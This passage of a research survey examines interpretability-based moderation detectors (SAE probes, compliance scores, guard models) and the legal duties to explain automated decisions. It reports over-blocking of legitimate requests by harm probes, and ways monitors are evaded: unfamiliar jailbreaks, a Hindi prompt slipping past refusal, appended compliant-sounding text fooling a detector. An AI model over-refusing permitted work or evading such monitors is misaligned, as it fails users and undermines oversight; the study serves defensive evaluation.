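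Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a less favourable result in 2025. They tested whether a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, using about 4,000 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only for a word count. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks not in the training data, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals.

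A plain linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features together fitted it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of this gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE discarded information about harm. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

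The features did help the team clean its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the comparison, so the plain probe also benefited from the features. They add that other researchers found similar flaws without an SAE, by reading the texts to which a plain probe gave the highest scores.

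Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment did not test SAEs fairly. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a few-feature classifier that generalised better than a plain probe. He would rather test whether people can improve a classifier by using their understanding to exclude particular features. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a wide gap suggests the SAE had not found the right concepts.

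On this evidence, a moderation service should use the plain probe as its detector, even if Marks is right about what the experiment shows about SAEs in general. It could run an SAE alongside the probe to supply reasons, but those reasons would come from a different classifier than the one that raised the flag, and the two could disagree.

### How features get their labels

Researchers label a feature by showing a language model passages on which the feature is strongly active, weakly active and inactive, and asking it to describe the pattern. To check the label, they give a model the label and some text, and ask it to predict how active the feature will be on that text. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

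Suppose a feature's actual activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the activations predicted from its label are 0, 8, 8 and 0. The prediction is correct for the first and third tokens, but it wrongly has the feature active on the second and inactive on the fourth. The correlation between the actual and predicted activations is 0.30.

*Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) obtained labels of roughly that quality for features about pornography, politics, violence and terror. The team, led from Alibaba, trained SAEs on the small open model Qwen2.5-3B. To find relevant features, they used pairs of texts that differed, as far as possible, only in whether they contained the concept, and looked for features active on one text but not the other. They labelled 1,758 features in all. When they compared three models as label writers, DeepSeek-R1's labels scored 0.33 on average, Claude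 3.7 Sonnet's 0.29 and QwQ-32B's 0.19. About 80% of DeepSeek-R1's labels scored above 0.2, the team's threshold for counting a feature as interpretable.

The project mainly compared the computation needed by two methods. The baseline predicts a feature's activity token by token. The team split each text into eight segments and predicted only whether the feature was active in each. This needed about 55% less computation, and its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline's. The experiments do not compare a moderation classifier with a plain probe, so they show how to label safety features with less computation, but not whether the features catch more harmful content.

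The labels also depend heavily on the SAE's settings. The team found 1,160 safety features at the layer they studied when the SAE allowed 200 active features at a time. They found none when it allowed 2,000, although that SAE reproduced the activations far more accurately.

A list of active features can also omit information the model has. Weng and colleagues asked the model about the purpose of 20 pornographic websites and tracked three features associated with adult content. The model consistently classed OnlyFans as an adult site, yet all three features were almost inactive. In another case, it refused an English request involving child sexual exploitation but complied with a Hindi version, and one feature for sexual exploitation fell from 0.47 in English to 0.18 in Hindi. This is a single pair of prompts and the evidence is correlational, but it suggests that a classifier built on such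 features could be weakest where the chatbot's own safeguards fail. An inactive feature is therefore not evidence that a request is harmless.

Smith and colleagues also found that features active on more than a tenth of tokens often had no clear meaning. An average label score can hide this problem, because a large SAE has so many rarely active features with clear meanings that a few unclear ones hardly affect the average. Those unclear features would still appear in a moderator's lists far more often than the rare ones. The team therefore recommends weighting each score by how often the feature is active.

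People can supply the labels instead. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches per forum. They then tested the labels by steering, fixing the matched feature at a high value while Gemma 2 9B answered an unrelated instruction. A language-model judge rated whether the answer included the topic, followed the instruction and read fluently.

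Jørgensen and Hansen ran their test on AxBench, where SAEs had earlier done worse than simple methods. With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, though prompting still did better than both. They call their result a partial rebuttal of the earlier one.

Better labels only partly explain the improvement. The pair also selected promising features and chose a separate steering strength for each, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their old automatic labels. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. Steering towards baseball is a different task from detecting harmful intent, so the result does not refute DeepMind's.

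### Suppressing toxic features

If a feature influences what a model writes, a service could suppress that feature instead of flagging the text afterwards. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tried this on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a list of profane and derogatory words through each model, noted which features were active on the most words, and discarded any whose labels looked irrelevant. To suppress a feature, they subtracted a scaled copy of its direction from the activation at every token. The scale was the feature's highest activity in the SAE's training data, multiplied by a chosen strength from 0.5 to 2.5. They had the models continue 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic language and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity detector.

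On GPT-2, the best feature brought average toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but nearly all of the model's output was incoherent at 1.5 and above, so the low toxicity means little. On Gemma, toxicity fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5, and fluency stayed close to normal. At strengths of 1.5 and above, this method reduced Gemma's toxicity more than any of the five baselines, which included prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning. Goyal and colleagues could not tell whether Gemma did better because it is the larger model or because its SAE has a different design.

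GPT-2's scores on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most about 6%, even though its writing had collapsed. A service that suppresses features therefore has to check the model's writing directly.

A gentler method subtracts the direction only when a toxic feature is active. This kept much more of GPT-2's output at least partly coherent but removed less toxicity. Setting the features to zero, without pushing the activation further, lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Fine-tuning on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text did better on both models.

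Larger SAEs made suppression harder. On Gemma, average toxicity was 0.062 higher with a 65,000-feature SAE than with a 16,000-feature one, because the concept had split into several narrower features. Subtracting all of them together cut the difference to 0.01. The same splitting could confuse a moderator, who might see one strong reason for a flag as several weak ones.

### The dispute over single-meaning neurons

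Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that these researchers had largely misread the evidence. AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately, calling them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

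He says a neuron acquires several meanings one after another, each developing from the last. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", some encoded web addresses and Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found words beginning with "pr". He also revisited a well-known neuron in an image model that researchers had described as detecting both cats and cars, and concluded that it detects a V shape.

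Dean W. Ball of OpenAI was extravagant in his praise, suggesting that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. One observer quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz said that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, regarded the work as merely fine. Mowshowitz considers it solid but in some ways overstated. He warns that the 90% is not directly comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7%, and that the result does not mean interpretability will soon be solved.

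If Cammarata is right, a moderation tool could list neurons directly, without losing information as an SAE does. Its labels would still need checking, because someone who has seen all the passages that activate a neuron can often think of a phrase that covers them, and a broad enough phrase will cover almost anything. As in the correlation test for SAE labels, someone given only the phrase should be able to predict where the neuron will be active. The "Do it yourself" neuron is a harder case for a moderator, because a flag might name its main function when the text had activated one of its offshoots. Cammarata expects a broad concept such as deception to consist of many finer parts, so even an accurate list of neurons could be too long for a moderator to use.

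## Whether a detector follows the written rule or the topic

A compliance check compares a rule with a set of facts. If a company's rule requires it to delete customer data within 90 days and a record shows that it kept some for 400, the company has broken the rule. The same record would comply with a rule that allowed 500 days. A detector that flags the record under both rules is responding to the topic rather than the rule. Moderation has a similar problem, because a security team analysing malware and a criminal deploying it use much the same vocabulary.

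In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues at Lexsi Labs (2026) say a detector has "rule blindness" if its verdict stays the same when someone removes or replaces the governing rule. They found rule blindness in every fast detector they tested, including guard models and probes.

### The Internal Compliance Score

To repeat their tests on many models, Sadhu and colleagues needed a detector that they could fit quickly. Their Internal Compliance Score (ICS) is a difference-of-means direction. Each text consists of a rule followed by a scenario, and the software takes the activation x at the last token of one layer. If m₊ is the average activation over compliant texts and m₋ the average over violating ones, then

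d = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

ICS = x·d

Dividing by the length of the difference gives d a length of 1. A higher score means that a text looks more compliant.

The team describes the score as calibrated from ten labelled pairs, each with one compliant and one violating text, but choosing the layer and the threshold requires further labelled cases. The team tested the score with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on OmniCompliance, a benchmark whose 20 domains include data protection, finance and platform policies. Ten pairs per domain gave a mean AUROC of 0.939. The paper's headline figure of 0.952 comes from larger training sets of up to 200 pairs per domain.

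On the same cases, the guard models Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 reached 0.908 and 0.749, but they had no training examples from these domains. The usual chance level of 0.5 is also too low a baseline for ICS, because random directions averaged an AUROC of 0.714 when the team kept the best layer for each, as they did for ICS.

### Removing the rule

The team then changed the rule in every text, refitted the score and measured it again.

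| What the detector received | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Scenario with its correct rule | 0.952 |
| Scenario with no rule | 0.955 |
| Scenario with another rule from the same domain | 0.955 |
| Scenario with a rule from a different domain | 0.955 |
| Correct rule with no scenario | 0.563 |

Removing or replacing the rule did not significantly lower the score in any of the 20 domains. The results were nearly the same on four larger models, except for small but significant drops in two domains on each of the two Qwen models.

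These results show that the detector did not need the rule on this benchmark, but not that it would ignore a rule it did need. A lawyer could also give the right verdict without seeing the rule if a scenario described a hospital posting patient records online.

### Benchmarks that vocabulary can solve

To test how well the scenarios' words alone predict the labels, Sadhu and colleagues used a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. It reached an AUROC of 0.896 on OmniCompliance, and a direction fitted to separate positive from negative film reviews reached 0.914. Before running the experiments, the team had required ICS to clearly beat the best of several such simple methods in at least 12 of the 20 domains, but it did so in only 11.

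By the team's criteria, four of seven public compliance benchmarks, including OmniCompliance, are degenerate, meaning that a simple word-based classifier scores highly and ICS doesn't clearly beat it. In SafePyramid, the text of the rule predicts the label without the conversation. In AIReg-Bench, which human experts labelled, document style alone gives an AUROC of 0.957. The team blames the practice of choosing a verdict first and then writing a case to fit it, because the wording then tends to reveal the verdict.

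On DynaBench, a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.982 when trained and tested on different parts of the test set, but did little better than chance when trained on the benchmark's official training set. A high DynaBench score therefore doesn't show whether a detector applied the policy or relied on vocabulary. One guard that accepts written policies scored 0.681 on DynaBench with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated one and 0.913 with none. It probably scored lower with a policy because the policy took up space in its limited input and pushed out part of the conversation.

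A bag-of-words classifier also matched ICS on average on unfamiliar datasets. The team pooled eleven compliance and safety datasets and tested on each one after fitting both methods on the other ten. Both averaged 0.728, but their scores differed widely on individual datasets. On OmniCompliance, ICS scored 0.783 and the bag of words 0.523, while on a set of legal questions ICS scored 0.549 and the bag of words 0.865. ICS fell to about chance when the team fitted it only on compliance data and tested it on safety data, or the reverse.

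### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

A fair test of whether a detector ignores the written rule needs cases in which the rule changes the answer. The team first tried pairing the same scenario with a permissive rule and a prohibitive one. Small classifiers trained on those pairs reached AUROCs of about 0.9, but they could have done so by detecting prohibitive language, without using the scenario.

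The design that replaced it pairs each of two rules with each of two scenarios. In one example, Rule A lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000. Rule B swaps the two limits. The bank has applied simplified checks to an account holding $2,500.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
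| Rule A: retail below $1,000, institutional below $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule B: retail below $5,000, institutional below $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict. A detector that ignores the rule must give each scenario, such as the retail account, the same verdict in both rows, so it gets exactly two of the four cells right.

Adding up separate evidence from the rule and the scenario doesn't help. Suppose the rules contribute r_A and r_B to a violation score, the accounts contribute s_R and s_I, and the detector flags any total above t. Flagging both violations requires

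r_A + s_R > t and r_B + s_I > t

Clearing both compliant cases requires

r_A + s_I < t and r_B + s_R < t

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives r_A + r_B + s_R + s_I > 2t, and adding the second pair gives r_A + r_B + s_R + s_I < 2t, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. A successful detector has to find the account type in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule, and compare that limit with the balance.

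Sadhu and colleagues built 200 of these sets of four across eight regulatory domains. A numerical comparison determines each label, so nobody has to judge whether a case is compliant. Random guessing would get all four cases in a set right 6.25% of the time.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| ICS, fitted on OmniCompliance | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
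| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Language-model judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

The best probe used activations from Qwen3-8B, a larger model than the team used for most of its results. It scored 11%, a little above guessing, so those activations hold some information about how the rule applies to the facts, but far too little for a usable detector.

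The last two rows both use Llama-3.1-8B as the judge and differ only in whether it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The team ran the reasoning version on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 85%. Even the lower end is far above every other result. This shows that a fairly small model can solve these cases, though it generates many tokens per verdict instead of one.

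### Finding the clause without applying it

Latent Policy Guard (LPG) is the most informative failure in the table because its developers designed it to take written policies into account. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations from the crossed cases, each with a list containing the violated rule and four irrelevant ones. LPG flagged 182 of them. It also identified the violated rule's position in the list 91% to 95% of the time, even after the team shuffled the list or added rules.

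When the team replaced the violated rule with its counterpart, which allowed the same conduct, LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of the flagged cases, compared with 44.5% when they deleted the rule. LPG's verdicts therefore depended somewhat on whether a relevant rule was present, but hardly at all on the limits it set. The irrelevant rules came from other domains, so LPG could find the right one by matching topics. In an audit log of LPG's output, readers would usually find the correct clause cited and could easily take that as evidence that LPG had applied it.

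### Do other models follow the rule?

Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two of the guards in the table, could not have passed because they sort text into fixed categories of harm and never received the rule. The paper acknowledges that their failure reflects a limit of their design and is not evidence about systems that do receive a rule. The evidence for rule blindness therefore comes from LPG, the one-token judge and the probes.

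In *Verdict Without the Rule* (October 2026), Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested four general-purpose models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by deleting the written rule, swapping it for one from another domain, or changing "must" to "must not". Averaged over these edits, only 7.0% to 9.4% of each model's verdicts changed, although the models had been right in about 90% to 92% of the original cases.

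Again, most of the cases probably didn't need the rule. For each model, the team picked out the 94 to 187 cases in which deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Swapping in a different rule changed at least 73% of the verdicts in those cases. This suggests that the models use the rule when the facts alone don't settle the matter, but part of the effect comes from how the team chose the cases. Removing the correct rule had already changed these verdicts, and a swap removes it too. Only one of the four models had a rate clearly higher than its general tendency to answer "compliant" or "non-compliant" would produce.

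The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, so a model may not have seen the relevant clause. A second prompt supplied the whole rule and asked the model to quote the relevant clause before deciding. This prompt did not significantly improve any model's accuracy on the cases where verdicts had been least sensitive to the rule, and it lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points.

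Other judges do respond to changes in a policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as judges of whether an AI agent's recorded actions were safe under a written policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. All but one of the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", the direction the lenient policy called for.

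This doesn't contradict the crossed test. A judge can comply with a more lenient policy by flagging fewer cases overall. In the bank example, neither rule is more lenient, and the answer depends on matching one limit to one account. Nobody has yet published results on the crossed cases for GPT-5.6 Sol or a similar model, but an 8-billion-parameter model succeeded when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that a larger one could do well.

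### Legitimate requests on a dangerous topic

In moderation, the correct answer often depends on the purpose of a request. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested whether harm probes can tell a harmful request from legitimate work on the same topic. He trained difference-of-means probes on five open models, using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. He set each threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests, then left it unchanged.

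The test used 450 matched pairs, which language models drafted and Schwarz reviewed. Each pair contained a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic, phrased similarly. Schwarz treated a group of 70 pairs as the main test.

| Measure, across the five models | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC on plainly different requests | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC on matched requests | 0.701–0.860 |
| Harmful matched requests caught | 94.3–100% |
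| Harmless matched requests blocked | 68.6–98.6% |
| Harmless requests blocked on XSTest | 0–1.2% |

Someone who checked only XSTest, with its harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, would conclude that these probes almost never block legitimate users.

Within pairs, the probes gave the harmful request the higher score 83% to 93% of the time. But a filter has to use the same threshold for every topic, so ordering each pair correctly isn't enough. Suppose a harmful question about locks scores 5 and its harmless partner 4, while a harmful question about malware scores 9 and its harmless partner 8. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful question about locks also blocks the harmless question about malware.

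Schwarz calls this pattern the Entanglement Wall and set numerical criteria for it in advance. They include a drop of more than 0.10 in AUROC on the matched requests and an average error rate above 20% even after he chose a new threshold using other matched pairs. Three of the models met all the criteria, allowing for statistical uncertainty, and the other two had mixed results. More flexible classifiers trained on the same 200 requests blocked at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

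The problem seems to be a lack of suitable training data. On the three models where Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs. This is consistent with the finding that clean twins reduce false alarms in prompt-injection probes. But a word-based classifier trained on the same pairs reached 0.955, so the labels of these synthetic requests can largely be predicted from their wording, and real requests may be harder to classify. Schwarz also assigned all the labels himself. GPT-5.6 Sol, which he used as a check, agreed with 94% of them, but its judgments gave less support to the claim that the two requests in each pair had similar phrasing.

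### What a topic signal is good for

A detector that responds to the topic can still help reviewers choose which cases to check first. A compliance department with 10,000 documents and time to read 200 would do better to start with those that sound like violations than to pick at random. Sadhu and colleagues tested a related use of ICS, picking one of several answers written by a model. On 541 prompts with checkable instructions about format, the answers picked using ICS passed 5.2 percentage points more often than those picked at random. But when an attacker with access to the score optimised text against it, the pass rate of the chosen answers fell from 70% to zero in a test on 20 prompts.

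In a cascade, a score that takes little compute could select cases for a judge that reasons step by step. But on the crossed cases, ICS ranked violations barely higher than compliant ones, so many violations that are apparent only from the rule would never reach the judge. To catch these, a company needs to send the judge some low-scoring cases as well, or every case that falls under a particular rule.

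### Tests to ask for

A buyer or auditor doesn't need access to a model's internals to test whether a detector ignores the written rule. The vendor should report how the detector performs with the rule deleted and with the scenario deleted, and how a bag-of-words classifier performs on the same data. If deleting the rule doesn't lower the detector's accuracy, the vendor's accuracy figure is no evidence that the detector applies rules.

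The buyer should then write crossed cases from its own rules, using deadlines, limits and exemptions for which the right answer is beyond dispute. It should ask for the share of sets in which the detector gets all four verdicts right, because a detector that ignores the rule can still get half the individual cases right. The vendor also needs to confirm that the system receives the full text of each rule.

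Verdicts should stay the same when only the wording of a rule changes. Weng, Feng and Xie moved exceptions from the middle of a policy to the front without changing its meaning, and three human annotators checked the rewritten policies. The rewording changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts, over and above those that changed when the team reran the same prompt. GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts on 6.8% of identical reruns, which accounts for most of its apparent sensitivity to wording. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more often after rewording than on reruns. The team proposes that agent-safety benchmarks publish a "Judge Card" with these figures for the judges they use. The ranking of the judges changed when the team used a different policy, so a buyer could ask a vendor for the same figures measured on the buyer's own policy.

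For moderation, the test set should include legitimate requests from people who work with dangerous material, such as security staff and toxicologists. The vendor should report the false positive rate on those requests at the threshold it will use. Thresholds also need checking in each area of regulation. When Sadhu and colleagues set a threshold to give a 5% false positive rate in one area and used it in others, the median rate was 7%, but it was at least 26% in the worst 5% of combinations.

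Testers should also try adding irrelevant text. Adding one sentence in the style of a compliant company to the end of a case made ICS miss 72.4% of the violations it had previously caught, compared with 3.4% for a bag-of-words classifier. ICS is especially vulnerable to this because it takes its score from the last token.

Some decisions depend on facts that are not in the text, such as whether a client has authorised a security test. Schwarz suggests that systems should use authenticated evidence of a user's role and permissions, and that a low risk score should not switch off other controls. A buyer whose rules depend on such facts should check that the system receives them.

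## What the law asks an explanation to contain

A person may not know why a decision went against them, even if the detector applied the right rule to the right facts. Several laws entitle that person, or an official who supervises the decision, to an explanation. Some of these explanations must cover how the system works in general, while others must cover one decision or the data that led to it.

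### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on organisations it calls providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one in its work. A bank is both if it builds a lending tool on another company's language model and uses it on its own customers. The duties below apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness.

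*Article 13* requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to supply information that helps explain an output. The phrase "where applicable" seems to allow for a system that has no such ability.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as a possible aid but does not require any.

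Annex IV lists what the provider must put in a technical file for regulators. Point 2(b) covers "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the main design choices. Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. Neither point mentions activations or circuits, although *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) calls mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, the obvious source of evidence for such a file. A provider could plausibly describe the general logic of a lending tool by setting out its prompt, the documents it receives, the rules that turn its output into a decision, and its test results.

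The Act's terms do not make clear how deep the description must go. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act uses "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and that this exposes companies to liability. They quote an earlier wording of Article 13, but the final text does not define the three terms separately either.

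Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that gives a right to the person affected. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the amended text, the right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

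### When the high-risk duties start

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 and Annex IV unchanged but postponed most of the duties. Articles 13 and 14 and the technical file requirement now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety law. Small and medium-sized companies, and those just above that size, may file the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

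The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical force before then, although a court could disagree.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to that system only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A bank could keep using an older lending tool without having to give Article 86 explanations, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Keeping the design unchanged may be difficult if the tool is built on a language model, because developers regularly withdraw old models. The amendment does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a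 significant change.

### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has covered automated decisions since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so the wording in force may differ.

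In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what that information must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough.

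The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

A company cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve the result. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may not apply when a person uses the system's output but has real influence over the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act can cover some of these cases.

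### Removed posts and refused credit

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service (one that stores content for users) must give a user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes their post, or suspends their account, because content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must set out the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the law or term the service relied on and why the content breaks it, and how to challenge the decision. It must be specific enough for the user to do so. Article 17 does not clearly cover a chatbot that declines to answer a question, because the chatbot is refusing to produce content rather than restricting something a user has posted.

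A probe's score helps only with the part of that statement that covers the use of automated tools. A list of active sparse autoencoder features could show a moderator what to look for, but it would not establish that the post broke a particular term. A detector's citation of the right clause would not establish this either, because Latent Policy Guard could find the clause without applying its limits. A person, or a judge model shown to apply the rule, has to connect the post's content to the clause.

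In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The lender cannot write only that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. According to the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how each one counted against the applicant.

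The commentary also describes one way for a lender that uses a points-based scorecard to choose its reasons for a refusal. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and gives the factors with the largest shortfalls as its reasons. Suppose those averages are 40 points for payment history, 30 for income and 20 for length of employment, and the refused applicant scored 15, 25 and 18. The shortfalls are 25, 5 and 2, so payment history comes first in the notice. A language model that reads a loan file and recommends a refusal doesn't assign points to each factor, so the lender needs another way to identify the reasons for the refusal.

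In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In a second circular in 2023, it added that a lender could not pick the nearest reason from the standard form if the real reason was different. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it remains even if the circulars were withdrawn.

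### The duties side by side

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What it concerns | Evidence that could meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | The system | Instructions, error rates, known limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider, for the benefit of overseers | The system, and each output under review | Source documents beside each output, warnings, a working override |
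| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(b) | Provider to regulators | The system | Design description, prompts, decision rules; possibly internal analysis |
| AI Act, Annex IV, point 2(e) | Provider to regulators | Oversight of the system | Tests of whether people interpret outputs correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | The single decision | Record of the system's role, main reasons |
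| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Organisation controlling the data to the person | The logic applied to that person's data | Data used, procedure followed, effect of changing the data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation controlling the data to the person | The single decision | A reviewer with power to change it, record of the review |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Hosting service to the user | The single decision | The content, the rule it broke, use of automation |
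| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | The factors that mattered most | Principal reasons, with tests showing they are the real ones |

### A refused loan

Suppose someone in an EU country applies to a bank for a loan of €15,000. The bank's software sends the application, six months of bank statements and the lending policy to a language model run by another company. The model retrieves the applicant's history from a credit register, which lists an unpaid phone bill of €240. The model then recommends refusal, giving unstable income as the reason, and a loan officer approves the recommendation.

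The applicant needs to know the real reasons, the data behind them and how to contest the result. If the phone bill belongs to someone else with the same name, that fact matters more than any account of the model's layers. The bank can find the bill in its record of the register's reply. But it cannot tell from the record alone whether the bill affected the recommendation, and a model's written reason may not match the process that produced its answer.

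The bank can test this by running the case again with one item changed at a time. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so it should repeat each version. Suppose it runs each version 20 times, with these results:

| Change to the application | Refusals out of 20 |
|---|---|
| No change | 20 |
| Income made steady over the six months | 18 |
| Loan reduced to €12,000 | 19 |
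| Unpaid phone bill removed | 3 |

The phone bill had by far the largest effect, so a letter giving unstable income as the main reason would mislead the applicant. The relative effect of each factor is the kind of information the Court described in C-203/22, and the bank can obtain it without reading the model's activations.

Changing one item at a time can miss reasons that overlap. If the phone bill and the unstable income were each enough for a refusal, removing either one would leave all 20 refusals in place, and neither would appear to matter. The bank could test pairs of items, but a file with 30 items has 435 pairs, or 8,700 runs at 20 runs each. In practice, the bank would have to group related items or test only the most likely combinations.

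The loan officer has to decide whether to accept this recommendation. To do that, the officer must check it against the bank statements and the register's reply, and know where the tool tends to go wrong, for example with self-employed applicants. A measure of the model's uncertainty, perhaps from a probe, could help the officer decide which cases to study closely, but so could error rates from past cases. Teodorescu and colleagues note that people have often performed poorly when overseeing algorithms. If the officer accepted 998 of the last 1,000 recommendations after about 20 seconds each, the bank would struggle to show that a person had made the decisions. The applicant could argue, by analogy with the SCHUFA ruling, that Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

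A bank's regulator under the AI Act is normally the national financial supervisor. Once the high-risk duties start, the supervisor needs the technical file, the test results, and evidence that the oversight works. An explanation of one applicant's result would not show whether the tool treats groups differently, so the supervisor should look for tests on many files. If the bank changes only the names on those files and the refusal rate rises, the names affect the result. A probe that detected nationality in the activations would not show that nationality affects the result.

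The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment, and for a human review, when the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data. For many personal loans, this right will apply about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties.

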